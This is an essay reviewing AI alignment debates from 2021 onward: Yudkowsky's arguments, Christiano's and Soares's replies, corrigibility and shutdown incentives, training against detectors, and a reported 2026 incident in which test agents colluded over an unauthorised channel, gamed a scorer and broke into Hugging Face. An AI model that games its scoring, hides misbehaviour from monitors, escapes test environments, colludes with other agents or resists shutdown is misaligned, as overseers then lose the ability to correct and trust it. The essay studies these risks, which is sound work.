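A system that pursued exactly what training rewarded wouldn't be safe either. The reward depends on what people or instruments report, and an AI can get a good report by deceiving the people or taking over the instruments. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knows a test that webcam images would pass only if the people off camera were safe. Human raters also make predictable mistakes. If they tend to prefer confident answers to accurate ones, for example, a system that learns their judgements perfectly will learn to give confident answers even when they are wrong.

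Christiano agreed with most of this. He thought there was probably no reward that anyone would want an arbitrarily intelligent AI to maximize. He agreed that training a system to earn reward doesn't generally make reward its goal, and that an AI learns facts about the world more reliably than it learns to be helpful. He was most hopeful about methods in which the source of the reward becomes more intelligent along with the AI.

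He thought evolution was a weak analogy, however, because nobody was steering it. Animal breeding seemed to him a closer analogy. If breeders selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he expected the resulting humans to stay friendly across the range of current human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the process carefully, it might break down only far beyond present human abilities.

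Kosoy was less optimistic, arguing that people in such a breeding programme might learn to manipulate the tests, and that breeders would have an easier job than AI developers because friendly humans already exist. Another researcher, who agreed with most of Christiano's reply, said he was quite uncertain how the breeding experiment would turn out.

Both analogies leave out something important. Evolution produced general intelligence, but nobody was trying to give that intelligence particular goals. Breeders do choose what to select for, but they have never bred an animal with human-level general intelligence. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this, objecting that people who dismissed the evolution analogy preferred examples in which no general intelligence had appeared. But evolution is only one example, so it can't show how often a process that someone directs would fail in the same way.

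### The sharp left turn

Yudkowsky concluded that an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations better than its alignment. Training corrects mistaken beliefs, because a system that misunderstands the world makes bad predictions. But it doesn't correct a goal that leads to the right behaviour in every training case and the wrong behaviour elsewhere. He also thought general intelligence had a fairly simple core, which explains why brains that evolved on the savannah could get people to the Moon. He saw no comparable core of alignment that a system could learn in training.

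Soares made this argument most fully in 2022, in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expected some team's AI to eventually start mastering subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without much specific training in them. He called this a "sharp left turn" and predicted that the system's alignment would not generalize along with its abilities.

Soares imagined a company called OpenMind that trains AI in video games and simulations. Its systems follow instructions, let certain characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. The staff decide that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the "sharp left turn", and its abilities generalize far beyond its training. What it learned about thinking accurately still works in the real world, because accurate thinking is useful everywhere, but its willingness to be shut down disappears,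 because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal.

He compared good thinking to a well that many kinds of training push a system into. Thinking well does not determine what the system uses its thinking for, and he argued that no similar well pulls its goals towards what people want. As the system gets better at thinking, it may also overcome habits its developers gave it.

Soares did not mean that the AI had to redesign itself, since humans overtook the other animals without understanding or controlling their own brains. He considered alignment about as hard as other sciences that people had mastered, although many believed he thought it was an extraordinarily difficult technical problem. But he thought people would probably have to master it before they had much experience with AGI. He was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the parts he thought mattered.

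His view is hard to test, as he acknowledged. He said that correct answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because he expected systems to score well on such measures before the turn. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might an AI that passed certain levels of ability without turning. However, he could only hope to recognise those levels when he saw them. He expected most sceptics to remain sceptical until it was too late, because most of the warning evidence he foresaw was already available.

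Christiano already accepted that knowledge was easier to instil in an AI than kindness, so he could agree that an AI's abilities might generalise further than its alignment. He disagreed about how abruptly this would happen, as he had in the debate about takeoff speed.

A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, compares this argument with the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. On that view, an AI that firmly wants to obey can apply that wish in many situations, including ones where it lacks skill. Pessimists ask how anyone knows that the AI has this wish, rather than some other motive that produced obedience in training. The review traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI will act on its own and how much people will supervise it, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Supervision matters because a person who checks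 each action can correct a wrong motive the first time it leads to a wrong action. An AI that works unsupervised for months may act on that motive many times before anyone notices.

### An AI that lets people switch it off

Getting an AI's goals right would matter less if the AI let people correct it. Yudkowsky argued that this willingness to be corrected, called corrigibility, conflicts with almost any goal. Even a robot that only wants to bring someone coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then bring the coffee.

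It is hard to set a reward that makes an AI willing to be switched off but not eager for it. Suppose an AI expects a score of 10 if it keeps working and 0 if someone presses the off button. It gains by blocking the button. If its designers raise the score for being switched off to 15, it gains by getting someone to press the button. Only a score of exactly 10 makes it indifferent, and the score it expects from working changes with every new situation. An indifferent AI also has no reason to keep the button working. MIRI had looked for a formula for an agent that would accept being shut down without trying to cause it, and had not found one.

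Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposed that an AI should try to satisfy human preferences while remaining unsure what they are. It would then have a reason to accept corrections, because they are evidence about those preferences. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains MIRI's objection using the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI isn't certain which colour that is, but it can act on its best guess. Uncertainty makes an AI defer only about the things it is uncertain about, so this one would not defer about whether to make paperclips.

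Yudkowsky thought people confused themselves by switching between two plans. The first is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so that nobody ever needs to stop it. He thought human values were far too complicated to convey on the first attempt. The second is to build an AI that has different values but still lets people stop it. He compared this to teaching an AI false arithmetic, as he had in the September 2021 chat, and expected the training to fail on new problems.

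Christiano thought MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility proved little. Kosoy disagreed with both men. She was also pessimistic about finding such a formula, but she thought teaching an AI human values was more promising.

### Looking inside and checking the work

Researchers wouldn't have to guess an AI's goals from its behaviour if they could read its thoughts. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that nobody could say what was happening inside large neural networks, and that GPT-3's thoughts were probably very alien. He also repeated his point from "Death with Dignity" that nobody would learn from a warning how to build a safe system.

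Using the warning in training may make matters worse, because developers can lose their means of measuring the danger that remains. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 candidate systems have dangerous plans, and developers discard the 90 that a detector catches. The share of dangerous systems falls from 10% to about 1.1% (10 in 910), but the detector can't recognise any of the dangerous systems that are left. Training a single system against the detector works in a similar way, because it rewards hiding dangerous thoughts better as well as having safer ones.

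Yudkowsky still doubted that people could check the plans of an AI that knew more than they did. Christiano replied that in almost every area of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than producing it. Kosoy agreed that this was true and relevant, and that Yudkowsky hadn't acknowledged it, but she doubted that anyone could make such checking foolproof.

Some researchers hoped to break an AI's reasoning into small steps and have a different person check each one, as mathematicians can check a formal proof line by line. Kosoy objected that most reasoning isn't like a formal proof. To judge a complicated informal argument, a person may have to learn a new way of thinking about the subject, which they can't do from one small step.

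Christiano thought Yudkowsky knew little about the state of research into interpreting neural networks. He would have been more sympathetic to the same doubts expressed with moderate confidence. In his view, Yudkowsky assumed that a future AI would find some way to cause trouble, even if nobody could say what it was, but didn't expect future researchers to find some way to make a promising method work. Christiano gave about even odds that training AI to imitate human thought would be economically competitive when transformative AI arrived. Yudkowsky doubted that such imitation could produce a powerful system, because people's words reveal so little of their thinking.

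In the last items in this part of the list, Yudkowsky argued against relying on AI systems to watch one another or on keeping an AI confined. He expected superintelligences to make deals with one another that left humanity out. An AI checking another's design might approve a dangerous one in return for a share of the universe, if each could verify the other's commitment by examining its code. He expected confinement to fail because people understand their own minds so poorly that a superintelligence might influence them in ways they wouldn't recognise even if they saw its plan. Christiano thought early systems would be too messy to understand one another's code, and that developers could train an AI to find good objections to another's proposals even if the two didn't have opposing interests. Kosoy warned that an AI might do this reliably until it failed on one critical occasion, when it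 would be too late to correct it.

Christiano thought the difficulties were real. He named ten comparable ones from a report by his own organisation. About half overlapped with Yudkowsky's, and he thought the other half were, if anything, more important. But he believed humanity could survive in several ways, including if alignment turned out to be easier than he assumed in his research. Kosoy also found Yudkowsky overconfident, but she accepted the point of his rocketry comparison, that surprises are more likely to hurt than to help.

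### What the models of 2026 could test

lc's item-by-item review of April 2026 was kinder to this part of the list than its overall verdict suggests. lc agreed that training doesn't instil its own objective, that human raters' errors are a problem, and that some failures may appear only in dangerous systems. Their main complaint was that phrases such as "far out-of-distribution" and "sufficiently powerful" did most of the work. A reader can't tell from them how capable an AI has to be before the arguments apply, and lc thought this was what Yudkowsky and his critics really disagreed about.

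lc thought Christiano had been right about distribution shift. To align GPT-5.4, developers needed methods that could cope with the step from GPT-5.2, not the larger step from GPT-3. They trained models on huge numbers of short tasks, and people then worked closely with those models on longer projects, much as Christiano had predicted. lc saw no sign yet of the sudden gain in ability that Yudkowsky expected to break many safeguards at once.

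One commenter explained why this record of harmless models might be weak evidence of safety. If AI poses no danger until its ability crosses some threshold, and that ability starts 50 units below the threshold and rises by one unit a month, developers would see more than four years of harmless models. The next equally small improvement could then be catastrophic. Another commenter thought Anthropic's safety documents showed the company becoming less sure that its models were safe, because the models were becoming able to hide the signs researchers looked for. lc hadn't read the documents but thought this was very possible.

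lc and the commenters also argued about whether models care about real success or only about appearing to succeed. One commenter said that no public method could reliably make a model care about the real thing. Another replied that earlier models more often made software pass its tests by deleting the tests, and that training had made this rarer. lc decided to remove the passage that had started the argument, admitting that it attacked a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. The decline in deleted tests is encouraging, but it doesn't show what the models want, since a model that only wants to look successful would also stop using a trick that people had learned to spot.

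lc was most puzzled by corrigibility. The agents of early 2026 were intelligent enough to understand the arguments for resisting correction, yet when users changed their instructions halfway through a task, they simply followed the new ones. lc knew of only one published exception, a 2024 experiment that Anthropic's researchers had set up for the purpose. A commenter expected resistance to appear as systems became more coherent. In a separate discussion, another critic complained that pessimists count every AI that is hard to steer as confirmation, and don't count it against themselves when the cause turns out to be easy to fix.

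lc rejected Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't follow the plans of a useful AI. Models were already much better than lc at finding security flaws, but lc could have understood everything they did if they had explained it. A commenter answered that a design for molecular machines might take people months or years to understand, even if every part of it made sense, and that an AI trying to mislead them would make the job harder still.

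Yudkowsky had made few predictions about near-term AI that anyone could score, and lc's review counted this heavily against him. A commenter found one from September 2022, in a prediction market that Yudkowsky had traded down to 25%. The market was on whether, by the end of 2026, people would understand any useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to researchers in 2006. Even this prediction is ambiguous, because he might have doubted either that researchers would succeed or that such patterns existed.

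Most of the arguments have a modest version that existing models can test and a stronger one that they can't:

| Argument | Existing models can show | Only far more capable AI could show |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment has to survive a distribution shift | Whether it survives each upgrade | Whether it survives once the AI could overpower people |
| Training doesn't instil its objective | Whether models cheat to earn a good score | Whether the mismatch leads them to seize control |
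| Abilities generalise further than alignment | Whether models behave worse on unfamiliar tasks that they do well | Whether there is a sharp left turn |
| Corrigibility conflicts with most goals | Whether agents accept new instructions and restrictions | Whether they accept them when resistance would succeed |
| Training against a detector teaches concealment | Whether models learn to hide misbehaviour from a monitor | Whether an AI can defeat every monitor people can build |
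| People can't check a powerful AI's plans | Whether they can check research by current models | Whether they can check plans beyond human ability |
| AI systems will cooperate against people | Whether agents collude when they can communicate | Whether superintelligences make deals by reading one another's code |

### The Hugging Face attack

Evidence on several of the testable versions came out after lc's review. In May 2026 METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, published a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents faked results, escaped from test environments or tried to cover their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

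A much larger incident followed in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI technology. OpenAI let Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR investigate, along with Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

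The agents' first aim was to cheat on the test. Many believed their assigned tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to make the automated scorer accept a false solution. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that a score is an unreliable guide to whether an AI has done what people wanted. However, OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their capabilities, so the attack is weaker evidence of how they would have behaved with those safeguards in place.

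The agents' behavior in July resembled his warning that problems may return after a first repair. They had been leaving one another notes since May. OpenAI took the compromised system offline and rebuilt it in early July, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. This doesn't test whether retraining would have lasted, because OpenAI repaired its computer system without changing whatever made the agents try to get around it. It does weaken the reassurance lc had drawn from agents that accepted new instructions from their users, because the agents in July worked around a restriction that was keeping them from a good score.

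In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger thezvi called the events "exactly what has been predicted". Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Cotra wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The attack is strong evidence against the view that ordinary training reliably produces agents that do what their developers intend. It is much weaker evidence for deciding between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because Christiano had also accepted that training doesn't instil its objective. He had expected failures to appear in systems that people could survive and study, as happened here. The agents' collusion doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's prediction that superintelligences would cooperate by reading one another's code, because these agents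 cooperated by sending messages, as people do.

The investigation is some evidence on whether people can check what AI does. The agents left so much material that reading it by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, and the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk found the AI analysis "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' reasoning. Christiano's claim that checking is easier than producing may still hold for one agent's work, but people could already no longer check the work of 1,200 agents without help from AI.

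OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week of a two-month episode. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of serious incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. They would try to find out what motives lay behind the misbehaviour and whether particular parts of the training produced them. Yudkowsky said in 2022 that nobody knew how to do this in general.

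## How other safety researchers answered the pessimists in 2022

Yudkowsky ended *AGI Ruin* with seven items, numbered 37 to 43, about the people working on AI safety. He argued that people stay optimistic about a difficult problem until they meet hard evidence that it is difficult. He thought the field was making no useful progress on the problems that would kill everyone, because its incentives favoured work that was easier to succeed at. He didn't know how to teach others to notice fatal difficulties for themselves, and he doubted that paying geniuses from other fields $5 million each would produce great alignment research. He wrote that reading his list could not make anyone a core alignment researcher, because such a person would have to be able to write it themselves. He also believed that a world that was going to survive would probably already have a plan, and that too few people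 had understood the danger.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano answered that Yudkowsky's claims about how research works were not grounded in the history of science or in research experience. He recalled that Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and had expected real AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry. Two predictions are a very small sample, but Yudkowsky had offered no better record to support his own view.

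### Soares's review of other people's plans

In July 2022, Nate Soares reviewed the field's plans one by one in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, asking whether each would keep an AI aimed at the intended goal after a sharp left turn. He wrote most of the review as imaginary conversations with the researchers behind the plans. He warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them, and he had shown only a few of the conversations to the people in them.

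One plan, Truthful AI, came from Owen Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors. As Soares described it, developers would train AI to be truthful and then ask it whether it was planning to deceive them. Soares replied that nobody knew how to make a very capable AI keep pursuing even a simple goal, such as turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Truth is much harder to specify than diamond, a particular arrangement of carbon atoms, because a definition of truth has to cover what the listener believes and which omissions count as deception. He concluded that the plan assumed a solution to the hard problem instead of providing one.

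In the comments on *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Cotton-Barratt replied that Truthful AI had never been an attempt to solve that problem. He hoped that standards of truthfulness would leave society better prepared for alignment, and that the subject would attract talented people who wouldn't otherwise work on anything related. He agreed that more people should aim at the central problems, but he didn't because he couldn't see them clearly and feared that a premature attempt would produce work he would later consider irrelevant. He corrected Soares about the paper's purpose, but his reply also supports the complaint that few people were working on the hardest part.

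Soares also doubted "eliciting latent knowledge", the main project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The project aims to train a second component, a reporter, alongside an AI to report what the AI knows, including whether it is considering deception, so that trainers could correct it early. Soares argued that the AI might gain abilities in ways that training doesn't control, much as people gained most of their technology through culture rather than genes. The reporter might also suddenly become unable to read the AI's concepts, as if scientists who had learned to decode what an animal sees then had to decode abstract mathematics. If the reporter did keep up, it would itself have gone through a sharp left turn, and someone would have to make sure its reports were honest.

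Christiano found this too vague to use. His group wrote down specific ways in which an AI's abilities might extend beyond its training, such as longer chains of logical deduction or continued trial and error after release. It checked whether the reporter would still be accurate in each case, and added any failure to its list of problems. He had found real difficulties this way but none that looked fatal, and he asked Soares for an example of a fatal one. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that describing a problem precisely can be the hardest part of solving it, so a group that works only on failures it can describe may never reach the important one. Christiano compared this objection to telling a cryptographer not to defend against a known attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard.

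Wentworth gives a good reason not to feel safe just because nobody has produced a fatal example. But Soares was using the sharp left turn to judge which research was worthwhile, and a danger that nobody can describe in any particular case is a poor basis for that judgment.

Other researchers disputed Soares's premise that a sharp left turn was likely. Rohin Shah agreed that his plans mostly didn't address one, but he thought it was unlikely and was trying to solve alignment in the situations he did expect. Richard Ngo thought Soares's view had perhaps a 20% chance of being right, and he wanted more people to prepare for that possibility. Soares could fairly say their work avoided the hard part of the problem only if he was right that the hard part existed.

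Soares summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". He counted at least 15 approaches and thought nine or more of them either assumed the key problem away or tried to avoid it. About three, all supported by MIRI, addressed part of it, but he expected them to need a century at the pace of the previous decade. He also saw promise in Wentworth's research on whether different minds naturally form the same concepts, and in much more ambitious work on understanding neural networks.

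Soares would have been more hopeful about a hundred largely unrelated attempts, even if he expected each to fail. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 5% with five attempts and 63% with a hundred. His pessimism therefore depends heavily on which projects he counts as attempts. He acknowledged that MIRI funded, or had offered to fund, nearly every researcher whose novel work met his standard, so MIRI's funding and his review were based on much the same judgement.

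### Christiano's nineteen agreements

Christiano opened his June reply to Yudkowsky with nineteen points of agreement. He thought powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, and that this was much more likely than people destroying themselves with weapons or other physical technology. He also thought catastrophically risky systems might exist soon. He didn't expect a clear alarm, and thought there might be no consensus about the danger until AI already posed a meaningful risk of catastrophe every year. Once AI had a large effect, he expected it to transform the world beyond recognition within years, and possibly months, much faster than most intellectuals seemed to imagine.

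About a third of the agreements are about how people might respond badly. For instance, Christiano saw strong political pressure to talk about how AI affects existing conflicts instead of how people might lose control of it. Even people who worried about accidents tended to think of ones that sounded less like science fiction and were much less likely to be existential catastrophes.

He also agreed with much of the criticism of the field. He wrote that no current plan had a particularly high chance of working "without a lot of iteration and modification". In his view, the field was in effect waiting to learn whether alignment was a serious problem, and would then improve its methods as it went. He would have preferred to start with a plan that at least looked workable on paper, in case the problem was severe and emerged quickly.

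Christiano also endorsed the advice in "Death with Dignity" against relying on a convenient assumption. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, someone who bets on one particular reason why will probably have picked the wrong one. He wrote that anyone who thought the situation looked doomed should try to maximise the log odds of success, because that leaves them ready for many kinds of luck.

In most of these agreements, Christiano says that something could happen or has a good chance of happening, and most of the disagreements that follow are about how sure Yudkowsky was. Two people can therefore accept all nineteen agreements and still give very different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Christiano's agreement also isn't independent confirmation, since he had been around MIRI for a long time and thought he understood its position better than almost any other outsider.

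### The poll at DeepMind

In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions on the arguments in Yudkowsky's list. Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues published the answers, without names, as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Respondents could choose answers ranging from "agree" to "disagree" and add comments. All eight had read the original list, but some worked from summaries of one or two sentences when they answered. They spoke for themselves and not for DeepMind.

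| Item | Claim | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human ability is no ceiling for AI | Among the most accepted |
| 2 | An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over | Among the most accepted |
| 8 | Useful abilities extend to tasks nobody wanted the AI to do | Among the most accepted |
| 14 | Some problems may first appear when AI is already dangerous | Among the most accepted |
| 16 | Training doesn't instil its own objective | Among the most accepted |
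| 18 | No reliable signal shows whether an output is aligned | Among the most accepted |
| 23 | Corrigibility conflicts with pursuing outcomes | Among the most accepted |
| 28 | People can't foresee all of a powerful AI's options | Among the most accepted |
| 36 | Human weaknesses make AI hard to contain | Among the most accepted |
| 6 | Somebody has to perform a pivotal act | Among the most rejected |
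| 24 | Researchers confuse themselves by mixing two approaches to alignment, both unworkable | Among the most rejected |
| 39 | Nobody knows how to train people to spot fatal problems unaided | Among the most rejected |
| 42 | Surviving worlds would have a plan by now | Among the most rejected |

The team was divided on another 16 items, including the claims that alignment generalises less far than capabilities, that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI, and that people couldn't check any plan powerful enough to save the world.

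These results make the team seem to agree with Yudkowsky more than it did. Krakovna and her colleagues noticed that respondents often agreed with an argument as stated but not with what it implied about the danger, and a single rating couldn't record both. Several respondents accepted, for example, that discovering a murderous plan inside one AI wouldn't tell anyone how to build a safe one. One of them added that conclusive proof that an existing prototype was trying to kill people would dramatically change the debate among AI companies and governments. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's view, because he had imagined managers carrying on after an uncertain warning rather than after proof.

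The team thought somebody had to end the period in which any careless developer could cause a catastrophe, but rejected the idea that a small group must do so by one dramatic, unilateral act. One respondent thought an AGI would be better used to explain the risks, improve regulation or advance alignment research. This person expected most of the world to oppose a few people's attempt to build an extremely ambitious AGI, and to be content with more limited systems that still produced great wealth.

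The respondents were less united about cooperation. One thought a worldwide agreement would be very difficult, but that cooperation among Western AI companies was feasible and might be enough. Another hoped that people could use narrow AI to help them cooperate. Soares had written a month earlier that the chance to get the leading developers to cooperate had passed in about late 2015, though he still supported attempts. Neither side gave much evidence. The disagreement matters because several respondents agreed with Yudkowsky that dangerous AI would be needed, but only if cooperation failed.

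Some of the sharpest comments were about the list's items on the alignment field itself. One respondent thought it "wild" to suppose that a field can make progress only if each researcher can invent all the arguments alone. Another said they had often written down the arguments on the list that they agreed with. In response to the claim that the field had no plan, one respondent argued that either it had one or many surviving worlds didn't have one either. In response to the item about hiring geniuses, a respondent asked what anyone had tried.

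Eight people from one team can't represent the field, and researchers who think alignment work at a leading AI company is useless are unlikely to join such a company. Looking back later, the poll's organiser guessed that the team would still answer much the same way, perhaps with slightly more disagreement, and was somewhat more hopeful about global cooperation. The organiser was also surprised by how little inclined language models were to pursue outcomes, given their capabilities. That observation looks less comforting since the Hugging Face attack, in which agents worked around restrictions to get a better score.

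### Grace's counterarguments and Leike's optimism

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) looked for gaps in the general argument for catastrophe instead of answering Yudkowsky's list. That argument depends on three claims all being true: that superhuman AI will pursue goals, that those goals will be bad, and that the AI will be able to overpower humanity.

Grace argued that "goal-directed" covers several different ideas, and that although companies will want AI that gets things done, such AI need not try to steer everything it can towards a single outcome. She also doubted that an AI's values would have to match human values perfectly. AI can draw convincing human faces although nobody could write out the rules for what a face looks like, so it might also learn values that are close enough. Finally, she objected that the pessimists' argument seemed to apply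 to corporations too, which have goals of their own and abilities far beyond any individual's but have not destroyed the world.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied to Grace point by point. They argued that earlier work had already dealt with some of her objections and that others no longer apply if the argument for existential risk from AI is stated slightly differently. They thought current alignment techniques would probably not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. They did not try to settle how hard alignment is, or whether people would solve it anyway in the normal course of building AI. They therefore defended the argument as a reason for serious concern, a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's.

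The example of the faces is also weaker than it looks. A program that draws typical faces does well, but one that searches for the image a face detector scores highest can produce something no person would recognise as a face. Grace and the pessimists disagreed about something close to whether advanced AI would be more like the first program or the second. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, written by someone who found all three claims likely, concedes that giving up any one of them would change the overall assessment.

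Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, explained in December 2022 why he was optimistic about the company's approach. OpenAI wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research and then use it to help align more capable systems. Leike thought this was a more modest goal than aligning a superintelligence directly. He expected people to find evaluating an AI's research easier than doing the research themselves. He was also encouraged that the most capable systems were language models, which learn a lot about human values from their training text.

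Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of plan because he believed any AI able to do such powerful research would be dangerous. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* gives an objection that doesn't depend on that belief. An assistant that helps OpenAI's alignment team could also help the rest of the company build AGI faster. Since an aligned AGI is probably much harder to build than an unaligned one, the critic thought it would be surprising if the assistant helped safety research more than it helped AGI development.

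The last step is doubtful, because the difficulty of a whole project doesn't determine how much an assistant can speed up its parts. Running thousands of experiments on a neural network is tedious for people and easy for AI, whichever project needs the results. The critic's other question, what the company would use the assistant for, is harder to answer. OpenAI could give the alignment team most of the assistant's time, but it would give up faster progress on its products.

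### Christiano and Alfour

On 11 December 2022, Christiano debated Gabriel Alfour by text. Alfour worked at Conjecture, an alignment laboratory that had started that year with a pessimistic outlook. He thought companies were racing to build AGI, that people were bad at solving problems like alignment, and that they had little time to improve.

Christiano expected alignment to receive between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1% to 5%, and he thought that much of the money would achieve little because funders can't tell good alignment research from bad. Christiano also thought concern about safety would slow development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario that ended badly. Alfour agreed, largely because the leading labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, were worried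 about safety.

They disagreed more about experiments. Alfour argued that people rarely make progress on abstract ideas such as corrigibility without many measurements, and that alignment offered few. Christiano answered that researchers could almost certainly study in advance how AI cheats to earn reward, and measure whether a remedy worked. He thought there was a better than even chance that they could also study AI systems that only pretend to be aligned before such systems became a problem, if they ever did.

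Alfour expected remedies that worked in the laboratory to fail in ordinary use. For example, an AI with internet access might keep notes online, and a tool that reads only the AI's internal numbers would miss them. Christiano asked whether AI would gain this ability only at about the time of the catastrophe. If it came earlier, researchers could see the tool fail and improve it. Alfour thought the ability itself would cause the catastrophe.

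Christiano then described how AI might help people supervise AI. A planner and a supervisor would be parts of the same network and see the same data. People would judge a random sample of the planner's decisions with the supervisor's help, and training would favour planners whose decisions they approved of. He thought this could fail if the judgements weren't good enough, or if the planner behaved well only until it had a chance to pursue other aims. Alfour objected that the planner would eventually propose plans unlike anything in its training. Christiano asked why the planner would cope with a new situation if the supervisor wouldn't, and didn't think Alfour's examples answered this.

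Alfour's main remaining worry was that even a well-aligned AI would become part of a larger, unaligned system of AIs and the tools they use. He compared this to the invention of language, which changed what people could do and what they wanted. Christiano replied that an aligned AI would consider these consequences when planning, so pointing to a later system doesn't explain where alignment first fails. But he accepted that an AI with only a notepad might disempower everyone without representing that aim anywhere inside its network. He also broadly agreed that the methods he favoured would do little against this kind of danger, so he mostly disagreed about how likely it was.

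Christiano and Alfour also disagreed about warning signs. Christiano expected to see failed attempts by AI to seize control, and thought they would persuade the leading companies to slow down. He imagined an experiment in which an AI behaves well while its overseer can correct it, but disables the overseer once it is clever enough to succeed. Alfour doubted that laboratory results would persuade anyone, and he thought an AI outside the laboratory wouldn't misbehave until it expected to win.

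## Whose estimates rose and whose did not

People who argued about AI risk in 2021 and 2022 seldom said how much their own estimates had changed. Showing that someone became more pessimistic requires two dated estimates from that person for the same event, with the same deadline and conditions. Carlsmith and Christiano each gave such a pair. Carlsmith's estimate clearly rose, and Christiano's stayed about the same.

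### What six researchers said, and when

Carlsmith's two figures are the easiest to compare, because he attached both to the same report and the same definition of catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares were already very pessimistic, and neither said when he had lost hope. In September 2026 Soares called human extinction "the most likely outcome", according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

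In August 2019, Christiano told AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, that he guessed failure to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation (*Conversation with Paul Christiano*). In December 2021, he told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that it made the future "10% or 20% worse".

Eli Lifland and Evan Hubinger gave figures only after the period had begun. In September 2022, when the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) published its estimates, Lifland gave his own as a 35% chance of an AI takeover by 2100. A month later, in his review of Carlsmith's report, he gave 30% by 2070. The lower figure covers thirty fewer years, so it does not show that he had become less pessimistic. In September 2026, Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. L.A. Times' *Is there really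 a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in the article, but the summary at the top changes it to "this decade", which shortens the timeframe by more than half.

| Group | Person | Earlier statement | Later statement | Event, deadline and conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented rise | Carlsmith | About 5%, April 2021 | Over 10%, May 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | His report and the notes he added to it |
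| Already high | Yudkowsky | No figure, but saw no way out through hard work alone, September 2021 | About 0% chance of survival, April 2022 | Human survival, no deadline | MIRI's published chat; "Death with Dignity" |
| Already high | Soares | 5% chance of success, 2014 | Extinction "the most likely outcome", September 2026 | Sufficient safeguards (2014); human extinction (2026); no deadline | A newspaper's paraphrase; Scripps News |
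| Roughly steady | Christiano | 10%, August 2019 | 10% to 20%, December 2021 | Expected loss of the future's value through failed alignment, no deadline | AI Impacts; Filan |
| No comparable pair | Lifland | None | 35%, September 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | Samotsvety |
| No comparable pair | Hubinger | None | Over 10%, September 2026 | Human extinction from AI within ten years | L.A. Times |

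The table contains one documented rise. It includes only dated statements about catastrophe, so it omits several participants in the debates, including Rohin Shah, Richard Ngo, Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher William MacAskill. Cotra's August 2022 revision was about when transformative AI would arrive, and Leike explained his optimism that December without giving a number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Holden Karnofsky at 50%, but the list has no dates. Any of these people may have given figures elsewhere, so their absence doesn't show that their estimates stayed the same.

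### Christiano's 10%, 22% and 46%

Most of the difference between Christiano's 2019 and 2023 estimates comes from what he was counting, so the increase is not good evidence that he became much more pessimistic. In 2019 he said 10%. In the spring of 2023 he said on a podcast that there might be up to a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reached human level (Fortune, 2023).

The 10% was an expected loss:

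expected loss = P(failure) × share of the future's value that failure would destroy

His figure included only cases in which people tried to build an AI that did what they wanted, and it turned out not to be trying to do that. He left out war, misuse and most of the other things people worry about. He also thought the loss would be greater if AI arrived soon.

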